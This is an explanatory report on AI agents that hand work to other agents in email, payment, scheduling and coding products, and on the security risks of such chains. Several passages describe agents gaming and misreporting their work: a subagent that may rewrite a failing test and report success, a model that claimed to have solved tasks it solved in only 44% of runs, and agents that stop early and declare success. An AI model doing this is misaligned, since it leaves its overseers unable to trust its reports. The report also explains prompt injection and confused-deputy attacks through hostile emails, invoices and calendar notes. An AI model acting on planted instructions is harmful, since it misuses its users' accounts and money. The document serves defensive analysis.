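# AI agents that call other agents: email, payment, coding and calendar assistants, and the risks of the chain

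## What does it mean for one AI agent to call another?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through software, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or making a payment. Many agents now work with other agents. A coding assistant starts helper agents to search files or run tests, a phone assistant passes a request to an agent inside an app, and a shopping agent deals with a merchant's agent. Two or more agents form an agent chain when each has its own context and permissions and the output of one prompts the next to act. Chains matter for security because a stranger's text can enter through one agent and affect what another agent does. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) observe in *When Child Inherits* that researchers have so far mostly studied how an attacker compromises a single agent, and know less about what happens next when that agent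 belongs to a network.

### From one model step to an agent

A language model on its own only generates text. It predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of a word), adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. It cannot open a calendar or send a message. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) writes that such a model suggests a list of steps and "you become its hands", working through them one at a time.

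A tool is a function that an agent can call, such as "send email" or "run command". The tool itself does not reason in language. The developer describes the available tools in the text that the model receives. To use one, the model writes a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software carries out the request and appends the result to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model writes an answer instead of another request. Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic defines agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

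A model's context is all the text it receives when choosing its next action. Cai and colleagues describe how the surrounding software assembles the context afresh at each step from the agent's standing instructions, relevant files and retrieved history. The results of earlier actions are also included. The developer's rules, the user's request and the body of an email from a stranger can therefore all be in one sequence of tokens. The next action depends only on that sequence and the model's training, and any part of the sequence can affect it.

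### A working test for a chain

An agent calls another agent in much the same way as it calls a tool. *Create custom subagents*, a user guide from Anthropic, describes how this works in the company's coding assistant, Claude Code. The main agent writes a message that summarises the task. A new agent starts with that message, its own standing instructions and usually the project's instruction files, but without the conversation so far. It does the work and sends a report to the main agent, which does not see the new agent's tool calls.

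A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts and gathers the results. A hand-off is when one agent passes a task to another, with some text and some permissions. Anthropic's reasons for using subagents include keeping bulky search results out of the main context, limiting which tools a subagent can use, and sending routine jobs to cheaper models. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to start with one agent and add specialists only when they materially improve something such as the isolation of capabilities, because splitting too early creates more prompts and more points that need approval.

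The two kinds of call look alike from the caller's side, so a test is useful. A call creates a chain if the recipient reasons in language and has its own context and permissions. Those permissions can match the caller's, as long as somebody can set them separately.

Suppose an invoice arrives by email. An email agent can read the user's inbox, write replies and send tasks to a payment agent, but it cannot move money. The payment agent can read the tasks it receives and a list of saved payees, and it can pay from the user's bank account, but it cannot open the mailbox.

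The email and payment agents clearly pass this test. The payment agent has to interpret a request in words, it works from the email agent's message rather than the email itself, and it can make payments, which the email agent cannot. If the developer replaced the payment agent with a bank function that takes a payee and an amount, there would be no chain of agents, because the function interprets nothing. A payment could still be wrong, but only the email agent would be making a judgment.

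A search or web tool with a model inside it is harder to classify. Claude Code has a tool for reading web pages. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), based on a developer's inspection of the tool's behaviour, reports that it takes an address and a question and returns just the answer. A third-party guide, claude-guide.machina.gg's *Web*, adds that the tool passes the page to a small, fast model, and the main agent receives that model's response instead of the raw text. The small model reasons in language and has its own context, which holds a page that the caller never sees. But it seems to have no permission to act, since on this description it can only answer, so by the test it is a tool. Its output, though, is prose from a model that has just read a stranger's page, and in that respect it is more like a subagent's report than a calculator's result.

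The label on the interface does not settle such cases. OpenAI's example of an agent that another agent calls "as a tool" is a summariser with instructions but no tools, so it belongs with the web reader. If that summariser had access to a bank account, the call would become a link in a chain, even if the calling code stayed the same. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) makes a similar distinction between tool and agent, saying that it "depends on the interaction rather than the code behind the endpoint" and that one system may offer both kinds of interface.

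Claude Code's "fork" is a borderline case at the opposite end, a subagent that inherits its parent's whole conversation and exactly its parent's tools. It reasons in language, but because it starts with the same context and tools, it is closer to one agent working in two places than to two agents. If an attacker had planted a sentence in the parent's context, the fork would start with that sentence in its own.

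### Four kinds of link

Two agents are most closely linked when one has just started the other as a subagent. Anthropic built its Research feature this way, and describes a lead agent that delegates to specialised subagents working in parallel. Designers choose how much information the subagent starts with. Cai and colleagues model three options, in which the subagent inherits all of the parent agent's memory, a selected part of it, or none. A subagent may also start its own subagents. Claude Code allows this by default down to three layers below the user's conversation, so a single product on one person's laptop can run a chain of several agents.

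In other systems, a developer has written the specialist's instructions and chosen its tools before the request comes in, and an orchestrator only decides where each request should go. OpenAI gives the example of a triage agent that routes requests to a billing agent or a refund agent. The specialist can take over the conversation and answer the user directly, which is the only case OpenAI calls a "handoff". Alternatively, a manager agent can keep control, call the specialist for a bounded job and write the final reply. Both are hand-offs in the broader sense used above, since a task and some text pass between agents either way. The difference matters for safety because only a manager that writes the reply has an opportunity to notice that the specialist's answer is odd.

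Agents from different companies need a common protocol, and two have become standard. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. A server lists the tools it offers and each tool's input and output. The application that runs the agent controls the connection. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects an agent to other agents. Each agent publishes a "card" that describes its skills and how to reach it, and other agents send it tasks and follow their progress.

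Jones and Blount illustrate the division of labour with a restaurant. The manager's agent uses MCP to read the restaurant's stock records, then uses A2A to ask a supplier's agent for an urgent ingredient. The supplier's agent may take several turns to handle the order and may propose a substitute. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that the protocol assumes the remote agent is opaque, so the caller gets a card, a task number and the states the task passes through, but not the remote agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This is commercially reasonable, since suppliers do not want customers inside their systems, but it also means that the caller cannot check what the remote agent read before answering.

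Both protocols are now used outside the laboratory. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's own announcement of its July release, reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. That count includes automated installations, so it indicates activity more than the number of users. The best evidence for A2A is a list of deployments. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back the protocol, and the phone maker Huawei has made it the standard link between its assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps. Celia can hand a long-running task to an app's agent, and Tencent's messaging app WeChat is integrating with assistants of this sort so that they can start messages and calls. The foundation hosts A2A and has an interest in its success, and it gives no figures for how many such tasks people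 run.

Some agents never address each other. One writes an email, a file or a calendar entry, and another reads it later and acts on it. Engineers sometimes build this on purpose. Cai and colleagues mention shared message queues and "blackboards", common stores where agents post work and pick it up. In Claude Code, subagents can keep memory files that a team shares along with the project's code, and most subagents load the project's instruction files when they start, so a line that one agent adds to such a file today can reach another agent next month. The link can also arise without anyone designing it, as when a sales agent at one firm sends an email and the customer's email agent reads it. In that case nobody has decided what may pass between the agents, and the reading agent may have no way of telling that another agent wrote the email. These links form a chain only if what the first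 agent writes sets the second agent to work.

### Why models confuse instructions with data

A prompt injection is text that someone plants in material an agent reads, worded so that the agent takes it for an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

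The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database cannot treat the input as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because inside the model there are no separate categories of instruction and data to enforce: "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark where outside text, such as an email, begins and ends, and can train a model to give their own instructions priority. Both help, but the markers are themselves tokens, and well-chosen text may overcome the priority the model has learned. Filters that look for known attack phrases are weaker still, because attackers can reword a request in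 endless ways.

David C concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection in the way they can eliminate SQL injection. This conclusion is based on how the models work, not on measurements of how often attacks succeed, so it could hold even for a model that ignores nearly every planted instruction. If it is right, developers cannot guarantee that such a model will resist every attack, and an attacker who can send many emails at almost no cost does not need a high success rate.

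### The confused deputy

The harm a planted instruction does depends on the authority of the program that follows it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the standard account of this problem, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates a user's source code, would write debugging notes to any file the user named. It also kept usage statistics in a file in its own system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had come across the name of the billing file told the compiler to write the debugging notes to it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, and the billing records were lost.

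It is hard to say which part was at fault. The code that wrote the notes was correct when it was written, and became dangerous only when someone else added the licence. A list of forbidden file names would need revising whenever the directory changed, and would block users who were entitled to write there. Hardy thought the root problem was that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from both the user who ran it and its own licence, and could not specify which it was using for a particular write. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority tricks it into using that authority for them. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. Users would give the compiler a capability for their output file instead of a name. A user with no right to write to the billing file would not have a capability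 for it.

David C applies the idea to language models but calls them "inherently confusable". Engineers can repair a deputy like Tymshare's compiler because its confusion came from how the system matched requests to authority, whereas a model's confusion comes from how it reads its input. Capabilities can still limit what a misled agent is able to do, but they do not prevent it from being misled. He therefore recommends fixed limits on an agent's actions. He also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under this rule, an agent that reads email from strangers should not have tools that no one would give to a stranger.

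On its own, the email agent in the invoice example comes close to keeping this rule, since it reads strangers' mail but cannot move money. But it can ask the payment agent to do so, and the payment agent sees only a request from the user's own email agent, even though a stranger wrote the entire invoice behind that request. Whether the invoice can trigger a payment depends on what the payment agent accepts as evidence that the user wants the bill paid.

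## Which personal and office assistants pass work between agents?

Personal assistants on sale in late 2026 usually have a single agent that reads the mail, checks the calendar, browses the web and pays, using the apps around it as tools. Few divide the work as in the invoice example, where one agent reads the mail and another controls the bank account. Chains appear when such an assistant starts other agents for long jobs, when a company gives agents their own accounts and duties, or when one person's assistant writes to another's. The makers describe apps and approvals in some detail but reveal much less about hand-offs, so some of the chains below are inferences from how a product behaves.

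### One agent with many apps

At its developer conference on 29 September 2026, OpenAI announced Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. According to *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026), each dot runs on its own cloud computer, which the owner can open at any time to watch the work. It can reach more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins and, with permission, work directly on the owner's laptop. People can talk to it in ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams, and it keeps its context when they switch between them.

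OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October list plugins for Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar that let ChatGPT find emails, check a schedule and update events. Plugins like these are tools, not agents, so 4,000 apps do not amount to 4,000 agents. When a dot reads an invoice and then pays it on a supplier's website, one model does both jobs, and a sentence planted in the invoice has to mislead only that model. An app would be an exception if its maker had put an agent behind the plugin. The dot's call could look the same, and the dot's owner would have no reason to suspect a second model.

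Early accounts of dots mostly describe one agent working alone. Riley reports that one tester's dot noticed he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer tried a wider range of jobs. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), his dot declined a radio show's request that clashed with his schedule and answered a bookkeeper's questions. When an insurance broker sent a form, the dot tracked down Newton's lease, looked things up on city websites and consulted budget papers to help complete it. The dot was reading text from outsiders alongside Newton's private files, with no second agent involved.

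When a dot has no assigned task, it looks through its owner's apps for ways to help. Riley explains that its connections are read-only during this "proactive research", so it cannot send messages or change anything. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, adds that owners can set Custom Rules to block or require approval for particular actions, and that owners must always do sensitive jobs, such as changing a password, themselves. OpenAI also runs a separate check before actions that could affect an account or share information.

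Approvals also differ in how long they last. The owner approves each purchase, as Keverenge (2026) notes in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. For a website login, the owner approves once, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the owner clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). OpenAI says that a password stored in the password manager 1Password never reaches the model, but a misled dot could still misuse the account while it is signed in. Xcelcor also reports OpenAI's statement that its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk without removing it.

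On 2 December, OpenAI added website logins and opened Dots to the $20 Plus plan worldwide. Personal accounts had previously needed a ChatGPT Pro subscription, which starts at $100 a month. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that the release also brought Dots to Plus and Pro users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, where regulatory approvals had delayed the launch. For large companies, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes dots as already "enabled by default" on ChatGPT Enterprise, whereas Ortiz describes a free trial until 13 January, when the default changes. An administrator who relied on the later date could find that employees already had agents connected to their work accounts.

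Meta released its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September, three weeks before Dots. It also runs on a dedicated cloud computer, and Meta says most uses are free. Reuters' *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026) describes Muse sending email and making payments through other apps. *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar* (Gangwar, 2026), published just before the launch, also lists handling tasks and tracking expenses in users' bank accounts. As described, Muse is a single agent with wide access, not a team of agents. According to Newsroom America, Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, which gives the company a commercial reason to make purchases easy.

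Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's company xAI, follows the same pattern. According to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, the bot takes most actions without asking. When an action needs consent, the bot shows a card with the proposed operation and its inputs, then waits. In *Approvals, security, and privacy*, xAI advises owners to set explicit limits on actions such as sending messages or invitations, making purchases and changing permissions. It also warns that an approval controls only the proposed action and does not reverse completed work. By the time a card appears, the bot may have read a good deal and taken several smaller steps that nobody reviewed.

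### When the assistant starts other agents

A dot joins a chain when it gives work to another ChatGPT session. In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) describes testing a dot called Boo for a few days before the launch. Boo read email, used Slack, and started and directed separate ChatGPT threads. ClawBeat's *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an issue of the newsletter Ben's Bites, gives a similar account. In it, a dot opens several chats in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or in ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's service for long assignments, and then reports on their status.

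This arrangement probably meets the test for a chain, with the dot as orchestrator and the threads as subagents. What passes between them is less certain, but the simplest reading is that the dot writes out the task as a person opening the thread would, and later reads the result. Knowing which of the owner's apps each thread can use, and whether the dot's Custom Rules also apply to the threads it starts, would matter more for safety. Shipper often had problems with permissions, and both Shipper and the dot became confused about whether a job belonged on the dot's own computer, in the main thread's browser or in a thread the dot had started. An owner who can't tell which agent is doing a job will find it hard to judge what that agent should be allowed to do.

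Since 16 October, the GPT-6 Pro model in ChatGPT has been able to use several agents that work in parallel on different parts of a task, according to OpenAI's release notes. Users can watch the agents work and, once a task is finished, inspect what each one did. Anthropic's Research feature is similar. The same OpenAI update improved the model's use of plugins and tools to carry out tasks, so its agents may be able to do more than search and summarise. OpenAI does not specify in the notes whether each agent gets every plugin or only those it needs for its part of the task.

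OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, leaves more of these choices to its owner. People run it on their own machines and talk to it through messaging apps. It can start a subagent as a background run in a separate session, and the subagent posts its result in the chat when it finishes. The owner configures the tools, including which ones a subagent can use, so the chain's safety depends heavily on one person's settings. ClawBeat notes that OpenClaw has traditionally kept its personality and memory in plain text files, whereas a dot relies more on connected services such as calendars, email and Slack. A memory file shared by several runs would link them, as it does Claude Code's subagents.

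### Agents with their own jobs in an office

A personal assistant acts for one owner, while office agents more often belong to a team, and some have their own accounts. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced workspace agents, which a team builds once and uses together in ChatGPT or Slack. They run in the cloud, within permissions that the organisation sets. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* reports that the agents have files, tools and a persistent memory and can request approvals. Administrators decide who can create and share them and which tools they can use.

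*Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of one of its example agents, a "Product Feedback Router" that monitors Slack, support channels and public forums and turns what it finds into prioritised tickets. Anybody who can post on one of those forums can put text in front of this agent. The router is a single agent, but it becomes the first link in a chain if a second agent works on its tickets. At OpenAI, dots already start investigating as soon as someone reports a bug in Slack. Both halves are documented, but it is an inference that a forum post could pass through the router to a dot. This would require no new feature, only somebody to point the dot at the router's tickets.

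Personal dots within one company appear to be less connected than this. Reynar imagines a software vendor emailing an office manager that a subscription will renew a month early. The office manager's dot may flag the message, but only to the office manager. The operations lead had planned to cut licences before the old date, and the finance lead had budgeted for it. Their dots work from their own owners' apps, so the two leads learn of the change only if a person passes it on. Reynar's company sells a product meant to fill this gap and has a reason to emphasise the problem, but the point fits OpenAI's description of a dot as "an extension of you".

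OpenAI is also piloting specialist dots, which come closest to the payment agent in the invoice example. An employer sets one up for a defined job "with its own identity, credentials, and access to the systems it needs". OpenAI has tested such agents internally on procurement, invoice processing and customer support. Riley reports that customers begin with narrow pilots in which OpenAI engineers help define each agent's responsibilities. If an employee's dot could send an invoice to a specialist dot, the specialist might be able to pay it when the employee's dot could not. That hand-off is an inference, since the documented pilots involve an employer giving a specialist a job, not one dot calling another. Microsoft is working with OpenAI so that companies can manage specialist dots through the governance and security controls in its product Agent 365, though agents managed in the same system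 do not necessarily exchange tasks.

OpenAI's Frontier, a platform for running company agents that launched in February, links agents less directly. Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026) reports that each agent gets a defined identity and explicit permissions, and that a shared layer connects the company's data warehouses, customer records, ticketing tools and internal apps. OpenAI writes that all its "AI coworkers" can refer to this layer to "operate and communicate effectively", and that they build memories from past interactions. This wording doesn't specify whether the agents communicate with people, with one another or both. Either way, a shared ticket could link two agents, as in the router example.

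Some office platforms let agents call each other directly. ServiceNow sells software for running help desks and other internal company services, and its agents are called Now Assist. AppOmni, a security company, reported in November 2025 that the default settings put these agents on the same team and let them discover one another. An agent given a task outside its skills can then pass it to a teammate whose description fits, and no administrator has to approve the pairing in advance. This lets a company add a new agent without reconfiguring the old ones. But an agent with few permissions can also use its teammates to take actions that its own settings would not allow.

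Microsoft and Google also sell tools for building teams of agents. Microsoft announced in May 2025 that agents made in its Copilot Studio could delegate tasks to one another. In October 2025, Google launched Gemini Enterprise, where a company can run its own agents alongside those from Google and other suppliers. With both products, whether the agents form a chain depends on how the customer connects them, and a company that builds only one agent has no chain.

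### Two assistants arrange a meeting

Scheduling is the everyday job most likely to bring two people's assistants into contact. The following example is hypothetical, based on features that vendors have released or announced. Priya, an architect, wants to meet for an hour with Daniel, a roofing supplier. Each has an assistant that can read and send email and see its owner's calendar.

Priya asks her assistant to arrange the meeting, and it emails Daniel. His assistant can start work without him opening the message. OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* explains that users can set up a task that runs when they receive a new Gmail message, or when there is a new Slack channel message or activity on a GitHub pull request. Once Daniel has set up such a task for his email, the sender determines when it runs. Everything in the email comes from outside, including the subject line, the body and any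 earlier messages quoted below it.

Daniel's assistant then checks his calendar for the next week. The calendar service is a tool, and other people wrote some of the text it returns, even though the results look like Daniel's own data. If a client invited Daniel to a site visit on Wednesday, for example, the client wrote the title and the notes. The assistant's context now contains Daniel's standing instructions, Priya's email, and text from everyone whose invitation is on the calendar that week.

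The assistant drafts a reply that offers Tuesday at ten or Thursday at two. Whether it can send the reply without Daniel's approval depends on the product and his settings. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* says that an event-triggered task pauses for the user's review if an action requires approval. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* adds that app permissions determine when ChatGPT can read from an account or act in it, but do not change the access that the outside service grants. When the review system in xAI's Grok Bot decides whether an action needs approval, it considers what the owner asked for in their own messages, and text from an email or web page "doesn't count as your request". Under that rule, Daniel's assistant can learn from Priya's email what she wants, but only Daniel can authorise the booking.

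The reply reaches Priya's assistant, which reads it and continues the task. Only text passes in this hand-off between the two agents. Priya's assistant has no access to Daniel's calendar and cannot find out why Wednesday was missing from the offer. It also cannot reliably tell whether Daniel or his assistant wrote the reply. Each side's text is outsider text to the other, even though both assistants work faithfully for their owners. If neither time suits Priya, her assistant proposes Thursday at three, and Daniel's assistant checks the calendar again.

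Once they agree, Priya's assistant sends a calendar invitation with a place and some notes. If Daniel's assistant accepts it, the notes stay in his calendar, and the assistant may read them the next time it plans his week. Outside text that arrived in a message Daniel might have looked at is now in a record his assistant treats as part of his schedule.

Dots and Muse already do much of this. Newton's dot turned down a request because of a calendar clash, and Shipper's warned that a new flight time would conflict with a meeting request in Slack that Shipper had not read. OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses. Keverenge describes an owner copying a dot into a scheduling thread to find a time for everyone, while Ortiz describes forwarding an email to a dot. Copying exposes the dot more, because anyone who replies to all can write to it, including another person's assistant. With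 forwarding, the owner chooses each message the dot sees.

OpenAI's existing text-message channel for dots is much narrower. According to its release notes, a dot can text only its owner, and only the owner can text the dot. That rule keeps strangers out, but it would also make a dot useless for scheduling with other people. Meta already offers a dedicated email address for Muse. *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (Bell, 2026) presents it as a way to give the agent specific messages without sharing the whole inbox. This limits how much private mail a misled agent could reveal, although a forwarded message can still contain a stranger's instructions.

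Bell (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* that Muse can also phone businesses for paying subscribers to schedule appointments and make reservations, and can wait on hold. If an AI agent answers rather than a receptionist, the call becomes a chain of agents, and the subscriber may never know.

### Figures on real chains

The few available adoption figures show how many companies use these products, not how often agents hand work to each other. Axios reported in February that dozens of companies had adopted Frontier, including Intuit, Uber and State Farm, but did not report how many of them run agents that pass work to each other. A2A has many backers, which shows interest in connecting agents but is little evidence of daily use.

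A useful figure would be the share of tasks in which one agent's output starts another agent, with a separate count for cases where the two have different permissions. OpenAI should be able to produce at least the first number for dots. ClawBeat reports that a dot's direct usage does not count against a subscriber's limits but the chats it starts do, so OpenAI has to record which chats a dot started.

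## How does a coding agent hand work to other agents?

Hand-offs are easiest to follow in coding assistants, because their makers publish rules for what a subagent receives, what it may do and what it sends back. In March 2026, Willison (2026) called subagents "widely supported" in coding agents and linked to instructions for seven products, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI.

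### One bug fix from start to finish

Suppose a developer maintains the code for an online shop, and some customers are getting their discount twice. She describes the bug to Claude Code and asks for a fix. The hand-offs in this example follow the documented behaviour of current products.

The main agent first has to find the code that calculates discounts, and it can give this job to Explore, a subagent built into Claude Code for reading code. The main agent writes Explore a short message with the symptom and what to look for, and sets how thorough the search should be. Like most subagents, Explore starts without the conversation history. It also starts without the project's instruction files, which Anthropic leaves out to keep searches fast and cheap. If a project rule matters to the search, such as ignoring a folder of outside code, the developer has to restate it in her request.

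Explore can read and search files, but Claude Code denies it the tools to write or edit them. Explore might report that the basket and the checkout page both subtract the discount, and name the two files. If it missed a third place where the shop subtracts the discount, the report won't show it.

Claude Code scans the report before the main agent reads it, because Explore may have read text that someone aimed at the main agent. The scan checks for passages that imitate Claude Code's own messages and for mentions of settings that switch off permission checks. Claude Code then breaks up an imitation with a backslash or adds a warning line at the top, without deleting anything. The report also comes with a header stating that any instructions or claims of approval inside it carry no authority from the user. Anthropic acknowledges that the scan does not judge whether text is malicious and does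 not replace restrictions on what a subagent can reach.

The main agent then edits the two files itself. Now it needs to know whether the fix works.

### Two kinds of test runner

In most projects, the test runner is an ordinary program that runs the project's tests and prints which passed and which failed. The main agent can start it with a command and read the output. This is a tool call and involves no second agent. Running the tests again on the same code normally gives the same result.

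When a subagent runs the tests, it reads the results, and the main agent receives only its report. Anthropic's 2025 documentation gives the example of a "test-runner" instructed to run the appropriate tests when it sees code changes, analyse any failures and fix them while preserving what the tests were meant to check. In the shop's case, the main agent's message would name the changed files and ask for the discount tests. Besides its usual instructions, the subagent would start with a snapshot of the repository's recent state. Unless its author restricts it, it inherits most of the main agent's tools, including those for editing files and running commands. Its report is a few sentences long, perhaps saying that all the tests now pass after one small correction.

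Those sentences are an interpretation. The small correction might have been to the discount code, or the subagent might have decided that a failing test was out of date and rewritten it. The subagent was told to preserve the tests' purpose, but nothing enforces that instruction. Taking away its editing tools offers limited protection, because it needs a command line to run the tests and can change files through it. Anthropic points this out about its own example of a code reviewer without editing tools.

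An agent's report that it has finished is also poor evidence that the code works. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work every time, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of its runs. That result covers agents submitting their own work and gives no error rate for subagents that report on tests, but it is a good reason to rely on the test program's own output. The main agent can ask a subagent to investigate a failure and then run the final tests itself.

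The subagent works in the background by default. When it reaches a command that needs the developer's permission, the request appears in her main session with the subagent's name on it. She can approve that one command or choose an answer that lasts for the rest of the session. Claude Code applies the second kind of answer to the whole session, including the main agent, so a developer who is thinking only about the test runner can easily grant more than she meant to.

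### Review and build

Once the tests pass, the main agent opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can examine before it joins the main code. On a company account with automated review switched on, this can start another set of agents that review the change. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes the service, which was still a research preview in August 2026. Depending on the settings, a review starts when a pull request opens, whenever someone adds to it, or on request.

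The coding agent doesn't have to write a brief for the review agents, which work from the change and the surrounding code. Several of them read the code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem, and Anthropic adds a verification step that checks the possible problems they find against how the code behaves. The review produces one overview comment and notes on particular lines. The reviewers cannot approve the change, which remains a human decision. If the developer asks the coding agent to address the comments, they enter its context and prompt further work, although no reviewer has sent it a message.

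Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company runs Code Review on nearly every pull request, and that the share receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The increase shows that changes are getting more scrutiny than busy colleagues were giving them, but the figures don't measure how many of the comments were right.

Finally, an automated build compiles the shop's code and runs all the tests on a server. The build is ordinary software, so it adds no agent to the chain, but it may have more power than any of the agents because it can hold passwords and access tokens. It also runs whatever the pull request contains. GitHub, the code-hosting service, treats its own Copilot coding agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project, so builds on Copilot's changes wait until a person clicks a button. GitHub added a setting that lets administrators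 remove the wait so that Copilot gets its test results sooner (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). In its settings guide, GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository.

That rule covers Copilot. If Claude Code pushes the shop's fix from the developer's laptop under her account, the build system will probably treat it as her work and may start a build immediately.

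### The defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Codex could handle the same bug in a similar way, with a built-in "explorer" agent to read the code and a "worker" agent to make the fix. The two products differ more in who decides to delegate. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex started a subagent only when the user explicitly asked for one. By September, OpenAI also let it delegate when a project's instruction file or a skill (a reusable package of instructions) called for it. A line in a shared project file can therefore start new agents, even if the developer using Codex did not write it. In ChatGPT Work, the highest intelligence setting, Ultra, can delegate without being asked.

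| Default | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts a subagent | The main agent, judging from the task and each subagent's description | The user, or project or skill instructions that call for delegation |
| Context | A task message, the subagent's own instructions and usually the project's instruction files | A separate thread, which returns a summary to the main one |
| Tools | Most of the main agent's tools, with a smaller set in the background | The parent's connected tools, unless the subagent's file changes them |
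| Nesting | Up to three layers below the main conversation | One layer in June 2026; the September guide no longer lists a depth setting |
| Running at once | Up to 20 | Up to six in June; Codex now chooses a limit if the user sets none |
| Approval | Requests appear in the main session | Requests appear in the command-line session; where none can appear, the action fails |

In both products, subagents start with the parent session's permissions, including its limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex runs with network access off by default and that, on a user's own machine, the operating system typically confines it to the current project folder. Subagents inherit these restrictions, so starting a search agent in Codex does not by itself give it internet access.

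However, a loose setting on the parent agent can override a strict one on the subagent. If a developer sets Claude Code to accept edits without asking, its subagents do the same, whatever their own files specify. Codex applies the access and approval choices the user made during the session to its subagents, even if their files set different defaults. This suggests that a review subagent marked "read-only" could start with permission to write. In Claude Code, removing a tool from a subagent should be a firmer limit, because changing the permission mode does not restore the tool.

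Claude Code's auto mode replaces many permission requests to the user with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. The classifier applies the main session's rules to a subagent's actions, then reviews the subagent's work and final report before the main agent receives them. Claude Code runs these checks only in auto mode.

OpenAI also sells tools for companies that build their own agents. With these tools, each subagent has its own context, but all of them share one set of files, and each inherits the credentials for connected services. The live record of a session shows when one agent starts or messages another, but it can omit the message's contents. To find out why a subagent acted as it did, a developer may have to look up its saved history.

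### Why builders split the work

A coding agent hands work to subagents mainly because a long context makes a model less reliable, even before the context is full. OpenAI distinguishes context pollution, in which bulky intermediate output buries useful information, from context rot, a gradual decline in performance as less relevant detail accumulates. A subagent can read a test log of thousands of lines and return only the failure that matters.

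Separate agents can also work at the same time, each with instructions suited to its job. In OpenAI's example of a divided review, one agent maps the relevant code, another looks for bugs and security risks, and a third checks outside documentation. The mapping agent runs on a faster model, and all three are read-only. OpenAI recommends starting with read-only tasks like these and taking more care with parallel writing, because agents that edit code at the same time can create conflicts.

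Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) adds three problems with the models themselves. In a long job, Claude may stop early and declare success, for instance after addressing 35 of 50 items in a security review. It tends to favour its own findings when asked to check them. It can also drift from the original goal, especially after the software has summarised a long conversation to save space, since each summary may drop a detail such as an instruction not to do something. Using fresh agents with narrow goals is meant to counter these problems. But the hand-off message and the report that comes back are also summaries, so splitting a job can lose the same kind of instruction.

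The best-known figures on the benefits of handing work to other agents come from research tasks rather than coding. In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* compared Claude Opus 4 working alone with a team in which Opus 4 led subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The team scored 90.2% higher on the company's internal test of research questions. For one question, the agents had to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

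Anthropic's agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a separate test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2% gain is therefore weak evidence that dividing work is better in itself. A fairer comparison would be with a single agent given the same token budget, although one context window may not hold that much text.

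Early versions of Anthropic's system started 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage" with no further detail, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear boundaries. It also judged most coding less suited than research to this kind of delegation, because fewer coding tasks can be split into independent parts.

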